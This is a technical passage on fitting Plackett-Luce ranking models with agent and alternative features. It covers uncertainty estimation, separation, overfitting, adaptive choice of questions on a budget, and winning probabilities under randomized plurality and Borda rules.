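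Bayesian sampling starts from a prior distribution for the matrix B and draws many values of B, each with frequency proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. It is the best choice when answers are few or nearly unanimous, because the draws show lopsided uncertainty that a single estimate and standard error would not show. It is also the slowest method. A system that chooses its questions one at a time would have to rerun the sampler for every possible answer to every question it considered.

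### Partial orders and mixtures

Rankings of only some alternatives can go straight into the log-likelihood. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) notes that under Plackett-Luce it makes no difference whether the agent ranked only those alternatives or ranked everything and then dropped the rest. But the reason for dropping an alternative must not depend on its place in the ranking. Suppose the agent with thrift 0.5 always omits the least-liked hotel. When that hotel is the Lodge, the Grand beats the Park only 56.9 percent of the time. Treating the answer as an ordinary comparison would therefore understate the difference between the two hotels. The analyst should record it as a ranked top two out of three.

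Less specific rankings take more computation. If an agent names five favourites out of ten in no particular order, the probability of that answer is a sum over the 120 orders in which the five could fill the top places. The log-likelihood is still concave, because any partial order is a set of inequalities between noisy utilities and the Gumbel density is log-concave.

Mixtures lose this property because the logarithm of their averaged probabilities can have many peaks. They are usually fitted with the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating how likely each agent is to belong to each type and refitting each type's B with those probabilities as weights. Analysts run it from several starting points because it may stop at a lower peak. For two types without features, Zhao and Xia (2019) instead match the model's probabilities for selected partial orders to their observed frequencies.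 On large datasets, this was faster and more accurate than an EM algorithm.

### The Gaussian approximation

To measure the uncertainty in the estimate of B, Zhao and colleagues approximate the posterior, the distribution of B given the answers, by a multivariate normal distribution. Its mean is the estimate, and its covariance matrix is J⁻¹, where J is the negative Hessian. The square roots of the diagonal entries of J⁻¹ are the standard errors of the coefficients.

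J measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. Under Plackett-Luce, J is the sum over all picks of the covariance of the available alternatives' features, with each alternative weighted by its probability of being picked. A pick therefore adds little information if the alternatives have nearly identical features or if the outcome was almost certain.

The covariance matrix also gives the uncertainty of a prediction. If the vector β lists the entries of B, the difference between two utilities is a linear combination c′β, and its standard error is the square root of c′J⁻¹c. Suppose the Grand's estimated lead in utility over the Park is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.3. The 95 percent interval for the lead runs from −0.19 to 0.99, so the corresponding interval for the probability of preferring the Grand runs from 0.45 to 0.73.

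The approximation improves as answers accumulate. With few answers, the true posterior may be skewed, and the prior, which this formula ignores, may matter. Zhao and colleagues start their simulations with 50 pairwise comparisons for nine coefficients, so the approximation may be rough at first, when the system already uses it to choose questions.

### Why splitting rankings overstates confidence

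If an agent ranks a over b over c, the comparison of a with c follows from the other two. A composite likelihood counts it as a third independent comparison, which makes J too large and the standard errors too small.

The size of the error is easy to calculate when agents are indifferent, so every ranking of m alternatives is equally likely. For one coefficient, let S be the sum of the squared feature differences over all pairs. Each pair adds a quarter of its squared difference to J, so one ranking contributes S/4. If the pairs were independent, the variance of the gradient would also be S/4, but it is (m + 1)S/12. The true variance of the estimate is therefore (m + 1)/3 times the variance given by J⁻¹.

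| | 3 alternatives | 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs from one ranking | 3 | 45 |
| True variance ÷ variance from J⁻¹ | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| How often a "95 percent" interval contains the truth | 91% | 69% |
| True variance ÷ variance with unsplit rankings | 1.04 | 1.15 |

The last row shows that the estimate is still nearly as precise as one from whole rankings, and the main fault is in the reported uncertainty.

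The correction is the "sandwich" covariance J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, where V is the variance of the gradient. Zhao and Xia prove that it gives the right large-sample uncertainty for their composite estimates. To estimate V, the analyst adds up the gradient contributions of all the pairs within each ranking, then measures how much these totals vary between rankings. If each person answers several questions, it is safer to total the contributions by person and measure the variation between people. If the model is correct and the answers are independent and used whole, V equals J on average and the sandwich reduces to J⁻¹.

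Bayesian analysts can adjust the composite likelihood itself. *Scalable Bayesian nonparametric regression via a Plackett-Luce model for conditional ranks* (2015) discusses two adjustments that apply only when the composite likelihood is a product with one factor per observation, as it is when pairs are grouped by ranking. In the indifferent case above, multiplying the composite log-likelihood by 3/(m + 1) would correct the variance exactly.

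Zhao and colleagues use J⁻¹ as the covariance, without the sandwich correction. They introduce their method using pairwise comparisons as the example, but derive second derivatives for a complete top-k answer. If each answer enters the likelihood whole, the composite likelihood is the ordinary likelihood, and their covariance needs no correction for splitting answers.

In *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*, Han and Xu (2023) still make a case for splitting rankings into pairs. Their variance formula for full rankings averages over every possible order, which for eight items takes 720 times as much computation as the corrected formula for pairs. In their simulations, the pairwise estimates had only slightly larger standard deviations than the full-ranking estimates. However, a group can avoid averaging over every order by computing J from the rankings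 it observed.

### Estimates that run to infinity

Suppose 50 employees each compare two hotels that differ only in rating, by 0.5, and all of them prefer the better-rated one. With a single rating coefficient b, the log-likelihood is −50 × log(1 + exp(−b/2)). It is −0.34 at b = 10 and −0.002 at b = 20, and it keeps rising towards zero as b grows, so no finite b maximizes it. Statisticians call this separation. It shows up as a coefficient that grows for as long as the optimizer runs, predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, and rapidly growing standard errors. In this example, the standard error is 3.5 at b = 10 and 42 at b = 20.

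Without features, the same thing happens to an item that everyone ranks first. *Modelling Time-Varying Rankings with Autoregressive and Score-Driven Dynamics* (2021) states Hunter's general condition for avoiding this. Whenever the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group must rank above some item in the first at least once. Dong and colleagues extend the condition to features. For B, the extended condition requires that for every nonzero matrix, at least one answer ranks an alternative above another to which that matrix gives a higher utility. A linear program can check this.

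Zhao, Liu and Xia offer a simpler condition that requires conflicting evidence on each feature separately, but it does not guarantee a finite estimate. Suppose two agents have features (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and both prefer the alternative whose only feature is larger by 1. Each agent feature has opposite signs for the two agents, so the evidence on it conflicts and the condition holds. But if both coefficients equal b, the preferred alternative leads by b for both agents, and the likelihood keeps rising as b grows.

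Regularization fixes this by subtracting a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood. A penalty on the squared coefficients is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. In the example of the 50 employees, a prior with a standard deviation of 2 gives b = 5.6, with a standard error of about 1 and a predicted 94 percent chance of preferring the better-rated hotel. The prior determines how close to certainty the prediction gets, so the group should report the prior and try others.

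### Collinear features

Collinearity is milder when features are only nearly redundant, but easier to miss. In the three-hotel example, price and rating have a correlation of 0.98. Suppose 100 nearly indifferent agents rank all three hotels, and B has only a constant column. From J⁻¹, the standard error is 2.1 for the price coefficient and 0.95 for the rating coefficient, but only 0.19 for the Grand's lead over the Lodge. As with the two cars earlier, predictions get worse when a new alternative is added. For a hotel with the Grand's price and the Lodge's rating, the standard error of its lead over the Lodge is 0.83.

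Typical symptoms are large standard errors on individual coefficients and signs that flip when someone adds or removes a feature. Exact redundancy can also arise from the model's design. Dong and colleagues prove that once every alternative has its own intrinsic utility, features that stay the same in every comparison cannot improve the fit. Such a model therefore cannot also determine the constant column of B without a further restriction.

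A coefficient with an unexpected sign may still be informative. In *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to Hong Kong horse races in which each horse had its own utility. A worse average finishing position in past races had a coefficient of +0.65, as if it helped a horse win. Without the horses' own utilities, the coefficient was −0.32. The researchers explain that once the model accounts for a horse's ability, a poor record indicates that the horse has been performing below that ability. Setting the coefficient to zero cut the number of correctly predicted winners from 44 to 38 in 229 test races, a small drop, but consistent with the coefficient being informative.

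### Too many coefficients

With ten features for agents and ten for alternatives, B already has 100 coefficients. If there are too few agents, the model fits chance patterns in their answers, so it fits the data used for estimation well but new data poorly.

Liu and colleagues used horse-racing data with 2,879 possible features and 885 races for fitting. They compared an unpenalized model with one that used an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The loss is the average negative log-probability of a race's finishing order, so lower is better.

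| | Features kept | Loss, fitted races | Loss, new races | Winners predicted, of 229 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no penalty | 2,852 | 15.2 | 49.2 | 37 |
| L1 penalty | 103 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 44 |
| Horse utilities only | 0 | – | – | 38 |

The gap in loss on new races is much stronger evidence of overfitting than the gap of seven winners.

Liu and colleagues also prove error rates for the penalized coefficients. When features alone determine utility, as in the model with B, the error is of order √(d₀ × log d / N), where d is the number of candidate coefficients, d₀ is the number that are not zero, and N is the number of rankings. Raising d from 100 to 10,000 increases this rate by only 41 percent, while raising d₀ from 5 to 20 doubles it. A group can therefore record many features with little loss of accuracy if only a few matter. If each item also has its own utility, the bound has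 a second term that grows with the number of items and shrinks as comparisons connect them better. In simulations with 1,000 candidate features, the method almost never selected an irrelevant feature but missed relevant ones with weak effects.

These results do not yet provide confidence intervals. The L1 penalty biases coefficients towards zero, and Liu and colleagues leave correcting this bias to future work. Intervals computed as if the analyst had chosen the 103 selected features in advance would be too narrow. For models without features, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews conditions under which normal approximations give valid intervals for item utilities, and *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) constructs confidence sets for the items' ranks from top-choice data without large-sample approximations.

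### How many answers are enough

For unpenalized maximum likelihood with features, Zhao, Liu and Xia bound the distance between the estimated and true coefficients. If the estimate is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the distance is at most

√(8(m − 1)²c²d × log(2d/δ)) ÷ (λ√n)

Here n is the number of agents, m the number of alternatives, d the number of coefficients and c the range of the feature values. λ is the lowest value that the smallest eigenvalue of J/n takes between the estimate and the true coefficients, and it is close to zero when features are nearly collinear. Halving the error requires four times as many agents.

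The bound is too loose for planning how much data to collect, as its authors acknowledge. For the three hotels with two coefficients and nearly indifferent agents, it requires about 240 million agents to guarantee an error below 0.5 with 95 percent probability. The Gaussian approximation gives about 8,000, which is large only because price and rating are so closely correlated. A group planning its questions will do better to simulate answers from a plausible B, refit the model, and see how much the predictions vary.

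Asking each agent to rank more alternatives also improves the estimate, up to a point. In simulations by Zhao, Liu and Xia with ten alternatives, the error fell as the number of agents grew, and rankings of only the top seven gave almost the same accuracy as full rankings.

If the regular group differs from the committee in unrecorded ways, more answers reduce the system's estimated uncertainty without correcting the error this causes. Suppose 70 percent of the employees who volunteer prefer the Grand to the Park, compared with 50 percent of the committee, and no recorded feature explains the difference. The 95 percent interval is 70 percent plus or minus 9 points with 100 volunteers, and narrows to plus or minus 0.9 points with 10,000. The sandwich correction does not help, since it measures only how the estimate would vary across samples of the same kind of people. To detect the problem,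 the system has to compare some committee members' answers with its predictions before using those answers to refit B.

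## Choosing which questions to ask on a limited budget

The matrix J measures how precisely the answers so far determine B. The system can also calculate how J would change after each possible question, so it can compare questions before asking any of them.

### The algorithm

Zhao and colleagues call each combination of an agent and a top-k question a design. Before starting, someone fixes the budget, the list of designs, the cost of each design, and an information measure G that summarizes the uncertainty about B in one number. The system collects answers to some random questions and then repeats four steps:

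1. Fit B to all the answers so far and approximate its posterior by a normal distribution.
2. For each design, average the value that G would have after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer. Subtract the present value of G to get the expected gain.
3. Divide each expected gain by the cost of the design, and ask the question with the highest ratio.
4. Add the answer to the data, subtract the cost from the budget, and delete the used design along with any that the group can no longer afford.

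When no designs are left, the system computes the winner distribution from the final estimate.

The second step takes the most computation. A full ranking of ten alternatives has 3,628,800 possible answers, compared with two for a choice between a pair. Azari Soufiani and colleagues avoid summing over all the answers by using the expected information at the current estimate of B. A system can approximate this expected information by simulating rankings and averaging. The formula of Zhao and colleagues uses the true B, which is unknown in practice, so the answer probabilities also have to come from the current estimate. Early errors in that estimate can therefore lead to poor choices of question.

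### Three measures of information

D-optimality maximizes the determinant of J. The volume of the confidence region for B is proportional to 1/√(det J), so quadrupling the determinant halves the volume. This protects against large overall uncertainty, but a system can also raise the determinant by refining coefficients it has already estimated precisely. *cvxoptdes* (2026) shows that maximizing the expected information gain is equivalent to D-optimality in a linear model with a normal prior.

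E-optimality uses the smallest eigenvalue of J, which is the precision of the least certain combination of coefficients. This protects against leaving some combination almost unknown, as can happen when price and rating are closely correlated. However, changing units, such as recording prices in cents instead of dollars, can change which question E-optimality selects, though it doesn't affect D-optimality's selection.

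Minimum pairwise certainty (MPC) is the smallest ratio, across all key agents and pairs of alternatives, of the estimated lead in utility to its standard error. If the Grand leads the Park by 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3, the ratio is 1.33. Maximizing MPC helps avoid leaving a committee member's order of two alternatives in doubt. Zhao and colleagues adapted the measure from Azari Soufiani and colleagues, who had applied it to the alternatives' intrinsic utilities.

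A small example shows how the measures can disagree. Suppose B has one coefficient for experience and one for skill, and their estimates are independent. A committee member prefers a₁ to a₂ by 0.15 because of experience, and a₂ to a₃ by 2 because of skill. The system can ask about either experience or skill, and each question uses the same amount of the budget.

| | Now | After the experience question | After the skill question |
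|---|---|---|---|
| Information on experience | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Information on skill | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Determinant | 400 | 600 | 550 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| MPC | 1.5 | 1.84 | 1.5 |

D-optimality and MPC favour the experience question, and E-optimality favours the skill question. If the two leads were swapped, MPC would favour the skill question as well, because it depends on the estimated preferences and not just on their precision.

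MPC can waste money on near-ties. Five key agents and ten alternatives give 225 comparisons, and some will probably be almost even. If one alternative leads another by 0.02 in utility, the agent has a 50.5 percent chance of preferring it. Getting the sign of that lead wrong would change the chance by only one percentage point, but the system would need a standard error of 0.01 to bring the ratio of the lead to its standard error up to 2.

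D-optimality has a different problem when the system divides the gain by cost. Suppose the determinant is now 1, a one-cent question would double it, and a four-cent question would multiply it by eight. The gains are 1 and 1.75 for each cent spent, so the system picks the four-cent question, even though three of the one-cent questions would achieve the same increase for three cents. Using the logarithm of the determinant corrects this, since the gains for each cent become 0.69 and 0.52. Zhao and colleagues define their measure as the determinant itself, which favours large questions if they applied it literally.

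### What a question costs

To estimate costs, Zhao and colleagues timed 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers ranked anonymous New York hotels by dragging them into order, using the average guest rating, the nightly price, and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. In one experiment, 202 workers fully ranked sets of two to ten hotels. In the other, 206 workers ranked their top k out of ten, with k from 1 to 10. The researchers fitted a straight line to each set of times:

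- a full ranking of l hotels took 5.33 × l seconds
- a ranked top k out of ten took 1.38 × k + 32.25 seconds

The two lines give different times for a full ranking of ten, about 53 seconds by the first and 46 by the second. The experiments used different workers, hotels and instructions, and the first line includes no fixed time for reading the task.

Once a worker had looked at ten hotels, ranking more of them took little extra time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that workers spend most of their time reading the descriptions and forming preferences, however many places they then fill in. Long rankings therefore give a lot of information for the time they take under the Plackett-Luce model. If agents have no preference among the alternatives, a pick from r of them gives information proportional to (r − 1)/(2r) on average. This is 0.25 for a pair. A full ranking of ten consists of nine successive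 picks, and their terms sum to 3.54. The following comparison divides these values by the measured times.

| Question | Information (random pair = 1) | Seconds | Information per second (random pair = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two | 1 | 10.7 | 1 |
| Top choice from ten | 1.8 | 33.6 | 0.6 |
| Ranked top four of ten | 7.0 | 37.8 | 2.0 |
| Full ranking of ten | 14.1 | 46–53 | 2.8–3.3 |

Well-chosen pairs would do better than random ones, for example pairs of hotels that differ greatly on the attribute the system has the least information about. The table also assumes that people rank their lower places as carefully as their upper ones. In the sushi test by Zhao, Liu and Xia, including places below the sixth or seventh made predictions worse, so a full ranking may be less useful than its share of the information suggests.

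The workers received 30 cents for an average of 341.5 seconds, or $3.16 an hour. At that rate, a comparison of two hotels cost about 0.9 cents, a top choice from ten 2.9 cents and a full ranking 4.7 cents. These are 2018 figures for one task and one interface, and colleagues' time would cost a committee far more per minute. The interface also affects how long people take. In *Minimizing Time-to-Rank* (2019), also run on Mechanical Turk, starting people from a well-chosen order instead of a random one cut average ranking time by up to 50 percent. So a group should first time its own questions on a few people.

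### The 2018 simulation

Zhao and colleagues then tested the algorithm on simulated people. Each of the 400 trials had ten alternatives, five key agents and 20 regular agents, each with three random features, so B had nine coefficients. The system could ask a regular agent to compare two alternatives, pick a favourite from all ten, or rank all ten. It started with 50 random comparisons and had $0.90 to spend.

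They measured error by the total variation distance between the true and estimated winner distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each alternative's winning probability. If the true chances are 50, 30 and 20 percent and the estimates are 46, 32 and 22 percent, the distance is 0.04, meaning that the estimates put four percentage points of winning probability on the wrong alternatives.

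All three measures did about equally well and beat random questioning. At $0.85, MPC had 15 percent less error than random questioning. It reached an error of 0.064 for 20 percent less money under randomized plurality, and for 23.5 percent less under randomized Borda. D-optimality almost always selected full rankings, while MPC and E-optimality mixed full rankings with comparisons. All three rarely selected questions about the top choice from ten, which are poor value, as the table above shows.

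Part of the saving may come from asking for more full rankings. The random baseline also included comparisons and top choices, and there was no baseline of full rankings from random employees. The earlier experiments by Azari Soufiani and colleagues come closer to isolating the value of choosing whom to ask, because every question asked for a full ranking. When agents' simulated preferences had a large shared component, E-optimality and the pairwise measure did better than random choice, but D-optimality did worse. Only a few of the differences in the simulations were statistically significant at the 90 percent level, and none were on real sushi rankings.

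The savings also leave out the 50 starting comparisons, which would have cost $0.47 at the study's prices. For instance, if random questioning needed $0.85 to reach a given error, a 20 percent saving would be $0.17, or 13 percent of the total including the starting comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also do not report the error from giving every alternative a 10 percent chance, which would show how much the system had learned from the answers.

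The test's largest limitation is that the simulated answers came from the same Plackett-Luce model that the system was fitting, with one B for both groups. The test shows that the algorithm learns B efficiently when the model is right, but not how well the chosen questions work when candidates are near-duplicates or when the committee differs from its colleagues in unrecorded ways. An algorithm that assumes the model is correct may never select the questions that would reveal where it is wrong. A group that checks the model's predictions against committee members' answers should therefore choose the questions for that check at random.

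### Looking one question ahead

The algorithm picks each question as if it were the last. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this can be arbitrarily worse than planning two or more questions together. For example, suppose E-optimality is the criterion and the information on each of two coefficients is 4. A single comparison can add information about only one combination of them, so the smallest eigenvalue stays at 4 whichever pair the algorithm chooses. Every comparison therefore has a gain of zero, although two different ones together would raise the eigenvalue. A ranking of three or more alternatives involves several picks and can raise it in one question, so E-optimality favours rankings for a reason unrelated to their price. Planning further ahead avoids this, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows too fast for an exact search.

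### Aiming at the decision

None of the three measures targets the winner distribution, which is the result the group wants. If every committee member has a thrift score of 0, the thrift column of B has no effect on their utilities, but D-optimality and E-optimality still favor questions that reveal how thrift changes employees' tastes. MPC avoids this problem because it covers only the key group, but it gives a near-tie for last place as much weight as one for first place, even under randomized plurality, where last place hardly matters.

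The same Gaussian approximation also gives a more direct measure. Let gₐ list the derivatives of alternative a's winning probability with respect to the entries of B, so that the variance of that probability is approximately gₐ′J⁻¹gₐ. The system could add these variances over all the alternatives and ask the question that reduces the sum most for each cent spent, so that it stops paying to estimate coefficients that cannot change the result.

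Later work on experimental design supports targeting the decision, though in other applications. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, choose experiments by the expected loss from the resulting decision. They tested the method on locating a source, managing an epidemic and setting drug doses, and found that many more designs were close to optimal for the decision than the usual information measure suggested. If the same is true of elicitation, a group may be able to use simpler or cheaper questions and still decide almost as well. *Action-BED* (2026) evaluates a whole policy for choosing experiments by the expected loss when the decision-maker later acts optimally on the data.

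*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) provides evidence closer to the hiring problem. It simulates one person who judges, with some error, how many times better one alternative is than another. The paper's method, ALEC, re-ranks the alternatives after each answer, then compares the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative that the leader has not yet faced. With 15 alternatives, 30 of the 105 possible comparisons and a medium level of error, ALEC found the best alternative in 68.2 percent of runs, compared with 61.4 percent for random questions and 60.6 percent for A-optimality, which minimizes the total variance of all the estimates. At the other two error levels, A-optimality beat random questions by three to four percentage points but remained behind ALEC.

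ALEC's advantage may be smaller when a lottery picks the winner. Comparisons between weak alternatives are nearly useless for finding the single best one. But randomized Borda gives weak alternatives a real chance of winning, so the system has to estimate their scores too.

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues asks every question in its budget, even if the result is already clear. The newer method of Calvo Pascual and Mazurek stops once the estimated probability of a loss of more than 5 percent is at most 10 percent, or when it reaches a cap on questions. This rule avoided 11 to 36 percent of the comparisons allowed after the start. The loss exceeded 5 percent in at most 9.5 percent of the runs that stopped before the cap. In the hardest setting, however, 72 percent of runs reached the cap without meeting the criterion. A group using a lottery could apply a similar rule to the standard errors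 of the winning probabilities.

### Minimax regret

A group can also choose questions without a probability model. In *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice*, Lu and Boutilier (2020) start from the rankings that are still possible given the answers so far. For each alternative, they find the maximum regret, which is the largest number of points by which it could trail the true winner. They then choose the alternative with the smallest maximum regret.

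Suppose three agents vote under the Borda rule. One has ranked a₁ ≻ a₂ ≻ a₃, another has only named a₁ as a favourite, and the third has not answered. Then a₁ has at least 4 points, a₂ can reach at most 4 and a₃ at most 3. The maximum regret of a₁ is 0, so the system can elect it without asking more questions. If it elected a₂ instead, the winner could have 5 points fewer than a₁.

If regret is still too high, the system identifies the alternative that could beat the current choice by the most. It then asks the question that could shrink that lead the most. Lu and Boutilier tested this method on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 3,662 complete ballots for 12 candidates in the Dublin North constituency. They compared it with random questions and with a strategy that tries to learn as much as possible about the rankings, whether or not the information affects the winner. The table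 gives the average number of questions per voter needed to prove who wins under Borda. A next-place question asks for the voter's next favourite.

| Strategy | Sushi, comparisons | Dublin, comparisons | Sushi, next places | Dublin, next places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce regret | 11.8 | 18.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Reveal most about rankings | 20.6 | 31.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Random | 20.6 | 31.2 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

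When the questions were comparisons, choosing them to learn as much as possible about the rankings worked no better than choosing them at random. This matches the A-optimality result at medium error, and here the answers came from real rankings.

Minimax regret gives a guarantee that does not depend on a fitted model. However, it needs answers from the committee members themselves, because it cannot predict their preferences from their colleagues' answers, and it treats those answers as certain. It also determines only the winner under a deterministic rule, not the chances under a randomized one. In the three-agent example, a₁ is certain to win or tie under ordinary Borda, but its chance of winning under randomized Borda ranges from 4/9 to 6/9, depending on the third agent.

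Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, compare the number of next-place questions a system asks with the fewest that would have proved the winner in hindsight. For ordinary plurality, asking everyone for a top choice takes at most about twice that minimum, and no method can guarantee a better ratio. For Borda, they give a method whose worst-case ratio grows no faster than the square root of the number of alternatives. By contrast, finding a lottery's exact probabilities under randomized plurality requires every agent's first choice, because each carries 1/n of the winning probability. Randomized Borda requires everyone's complete ranking. A group that wants a lottery with fewer answers must therefore use predicted rankings and accept their errors.

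### Full rankings by sorting

If committee members are willing to rank the alternatives themselves, a fitted model can still shorten the task. In *Preference Elicitation as Average-Case Sorting*, Peters and Procaccia build each ranking by inserting one alternative at a time. Before each comparison, the system calculates the probability of each possible position for the new alternative, then chooses a comparison that splits the total probability roughly in half. Plackett-Luce is convenient here because the same weights apply to any subset of the alternatives.

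The agent with thrift 0.5 has already ranked the Grand above the Park. Under the model, the Lodge is first with probability 0.18, in the middle with probability 0.29 and last with probability 0.53. The system first asks the agent to compare the Lodge with the Park. If the agent prefers the Park, the ranking is complete because the Lodge must be last. Otherwise the system also asks for a comparison with the Grand, so it asks 1.47 questions on average. Starting with the Grand would take 1.82 on average.

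The number of questions saved depends on how predictable people's preferences are. Peters and Procaccia prove that if each weight is at most half the next larger one, the expected number of questions grows in proportion to m. If the weights are 1, 2, …, m, it grows in proportion to m log m, as it would with no information about preferences. On real rankings, learning a model from earlier voters reduced the number of comparisons by an average of 10.1 percent. For sushi rankings, the Plackett-Luce version reduced the number per person from 23.4 to 21.1. Peters and Procaccia also warn that people may notice which order the system expects and accept it to save effort. A suggested starting order for drag-and-drop ranking carries the same risk.

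Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2015) also use sorting with Plackett-Luce, but to learn about the distribution rather than one person's complete ranking. They choose comparisons one at a time to find the most probable ranking or the most probable top alternative.

### Long lists of candidates

The 2018 simulation had only ten alternatives, so there was one possible set of ten to rank. With 100 candidates, there are about 17 trillion sets of ten, too many for the system to score. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for D-optimal design under Plackett-Luce that builds up a small collection of sets to show people, searching only a random sample of the possibilities at each step. This makes long lists manageable, but the design is still chosen to estimate the coefficients precisely, not the winner distribution.

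*Query-Based Committee Selection* (Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2026) compares simpler questions for electing a committee of the k candidates with the highest Borda totals. Voters could name their favourite from a set, their least favourite, or both, or split the set into a better half and a worse half. In 5,000 simulated elections with 100 voters, 100 candidates and 50 seats, repeated splitting gave the best accuracy for the budget it used. It recovered the exact committee with a budget of about 130,000 units, while some other strategies needed about ten times as much. Dividing the budget equally among voters usually worked slightly better than questioning one voter fully before moving to the next.

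The result depends on assumptions about how demanding each question is. Zimet and colleagues derived one formula for this from general principles about mental effort and another from computing time, and did not time any voters. Under the effort formula, ranking ten alternatives in full is about six times as demanding as naming a favourite. In the Mechanical Turk study, it took only 1.4 to 1.6 times as long. Using measured times could therefore favour full rankings where the formula favours splits. Filling 50 seats from 100 candidates may also have helped splitting, because a voter's first split separates out exactly 50 candidates. That split is less useful to a group choosing one winner.

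A group can still use split answers without fitting a model. Zimet and colleagues give each candidate in an unranked set the average points for the places the set covers. If a voter puts a and b above c and d, a and b get 2.5 Borda points each, and c and d get 0.5. The total is the same as for a full ranking, so a group could run randomized Borda directly on these points. It would need answers from every committee member, but it wouldn't have to assume that members share the same tastes.

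## Computing each alternative's probability of winning

Once the budget is spent, the system has an estimate of B, which it uses to compute a probability for every ranking each key agent might hold. With n key agents and m alternatives, there are (m!)ⁿ possible profiles. The 2018 simulation, with five key agents and ten alternatives, has about 6 × 10³² of them, far too many to list. A randomized scoring rule doesn't require listing them because, as Zhao and colleagues prove, an alternative's probability of winning is proportional to its expected score summed over the agents.

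### The expected-score theorem

Let X(j, a) be the number of points agent j gives to alternative a. It is random because j's ranking is uncertain. Whatever the ranking, the agent hands out the same total, S = s₁ + … + sₘ, so the points in every profile sum to nS. For a known profile, the rule elects a with probability

P(a wins | profile) = [X(1, a) + … + X(n, a)] ÷ nS

The overall probability is the average of this fraction over all profiles, weighted by how likely each one is. Since nS is the same in every profile, it comes outside the average, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

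P(a wins) = [E X(1, a) + … + E X(n, a)] ÷ nS

Each expectation on the right involves only one agent's ranking, so a single problem with (m!)ⁿ cases becomes n separate problems, one per agent.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the agents' rankings are independent, but the proof doesn't use this assumption, because expectations add even for dependent quantities. The theorem therefore still holds when B is uncertain, although an error in a shared coefficient shifts the predictions for all agents at once and makes their rankings dependent. In that case, the system should compute the winning probabilities for many plausible values of B and average them, because using only the average B can give a different answer. Suppose one agent chooses between two alternatives, and a's utility minus the other's is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The agent chooses a with probability 0.5 in the first case and 0.881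 in the second, or 0.690 on average. Putting the average difference of 1 into the formula gives 0.731.

### Formulas for plurality and Borda

Under plurality, an agent's expected score for a is the probability of ranking a first. Writing wⱼ(a) for agent j's weight on a, the theorem gives

P(a wins) = (1/n) × sum over agents j of wⱼ(a) ÷ (sum of j's weights)

An agent's Borda score for a counts the alternatives ranked below it, so it is a sum of m − 1 terms, one for each rival b, equal to 1 if the agent ranks a above b and 0 otherwise. The expected value of each term is the probability that the agent prefers a to b. Each agent hands out m(m − 1)/2 points, so

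P(a wins) = 2/(n × m × (m − 1)) × sum over agents j and rivals b of wⱼ(a) ÷ (wⱼ(a) + wⱼ(b))

Zhao and colleagues call the Borda identity a known result, though the only written proof they could find covered three alternatives.

The formula also requires that the probability of ranking a above b be the same in a full ranking as in a direct comparison. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves this using the exponential waiting times used to derive the model. The agent ranks a above b exactly when a finishes before b, regardless of the other alternatives' times.

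In a small example, three agents rank three alternatives, A, B and C. Agent 1 gives them weights (6, 3, 1), agent 2 gives them (1, 3, 6), and agent 3 gives them (5, 4, 1). A is above B in three of the six possible rankings: A ≻ B ≻ C, A ≻ C ≻ B and C ≻ A ≻ B. For agent 1, these rankings have probabilities 0.450, 0.150 and 0.067, so agent 1 ranks A above B with probability 0.667, or 6/9.

| | First choice: A | B | C | Borda points: A | B | C |
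|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.524 | 1.083 | 0.393 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.393 | 1.083 | 1.524 |
| Agent 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.389 | 1.244 | 0.367 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3.306 | 3.411 | 2.283 |
| Winning probability | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.367 | 0.379 | 0.254 |

Agent 1's expected points for A, for example, are 6/9 + 6/7 = 1.524, the sum of the probabilities that the agent ranks A above B and above C. The product of these probabilities is 0.571, but the chance that A comes first is 0.6, because an agent who has ranked A above B is more likely to have ranked it above C as well. This dependence does not affect expected Borda points, because they are a sum of the probabilities.

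### Why the likeliest winner changes with the rule

With the same predictions, A is most likely to win under plurality and B under Borda. Two more rules help to explain the switch. The harmonic rule gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The k-approval rule gives one point to each of an agent's top k alternatives and none to the rest. *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules* (Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2023) studies both, among other rules, as lotteries simple enough to explain to the people they affect.

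| Rule | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0 | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Harmonic | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.299 |
| Borda | 2, 1, 0 | 0.367 | 0.379 | 0.254 |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0 | 0.351 | 0.402 | 0.247 |

The explanation lies in how often each alternative takes each place, averaged over the three agents:

| | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.400 | 0.302 | 0.298 |
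| B | 0.333 | 0.470 | 0.196 |
| C | 0.267 | 0.228 | 0.506 |

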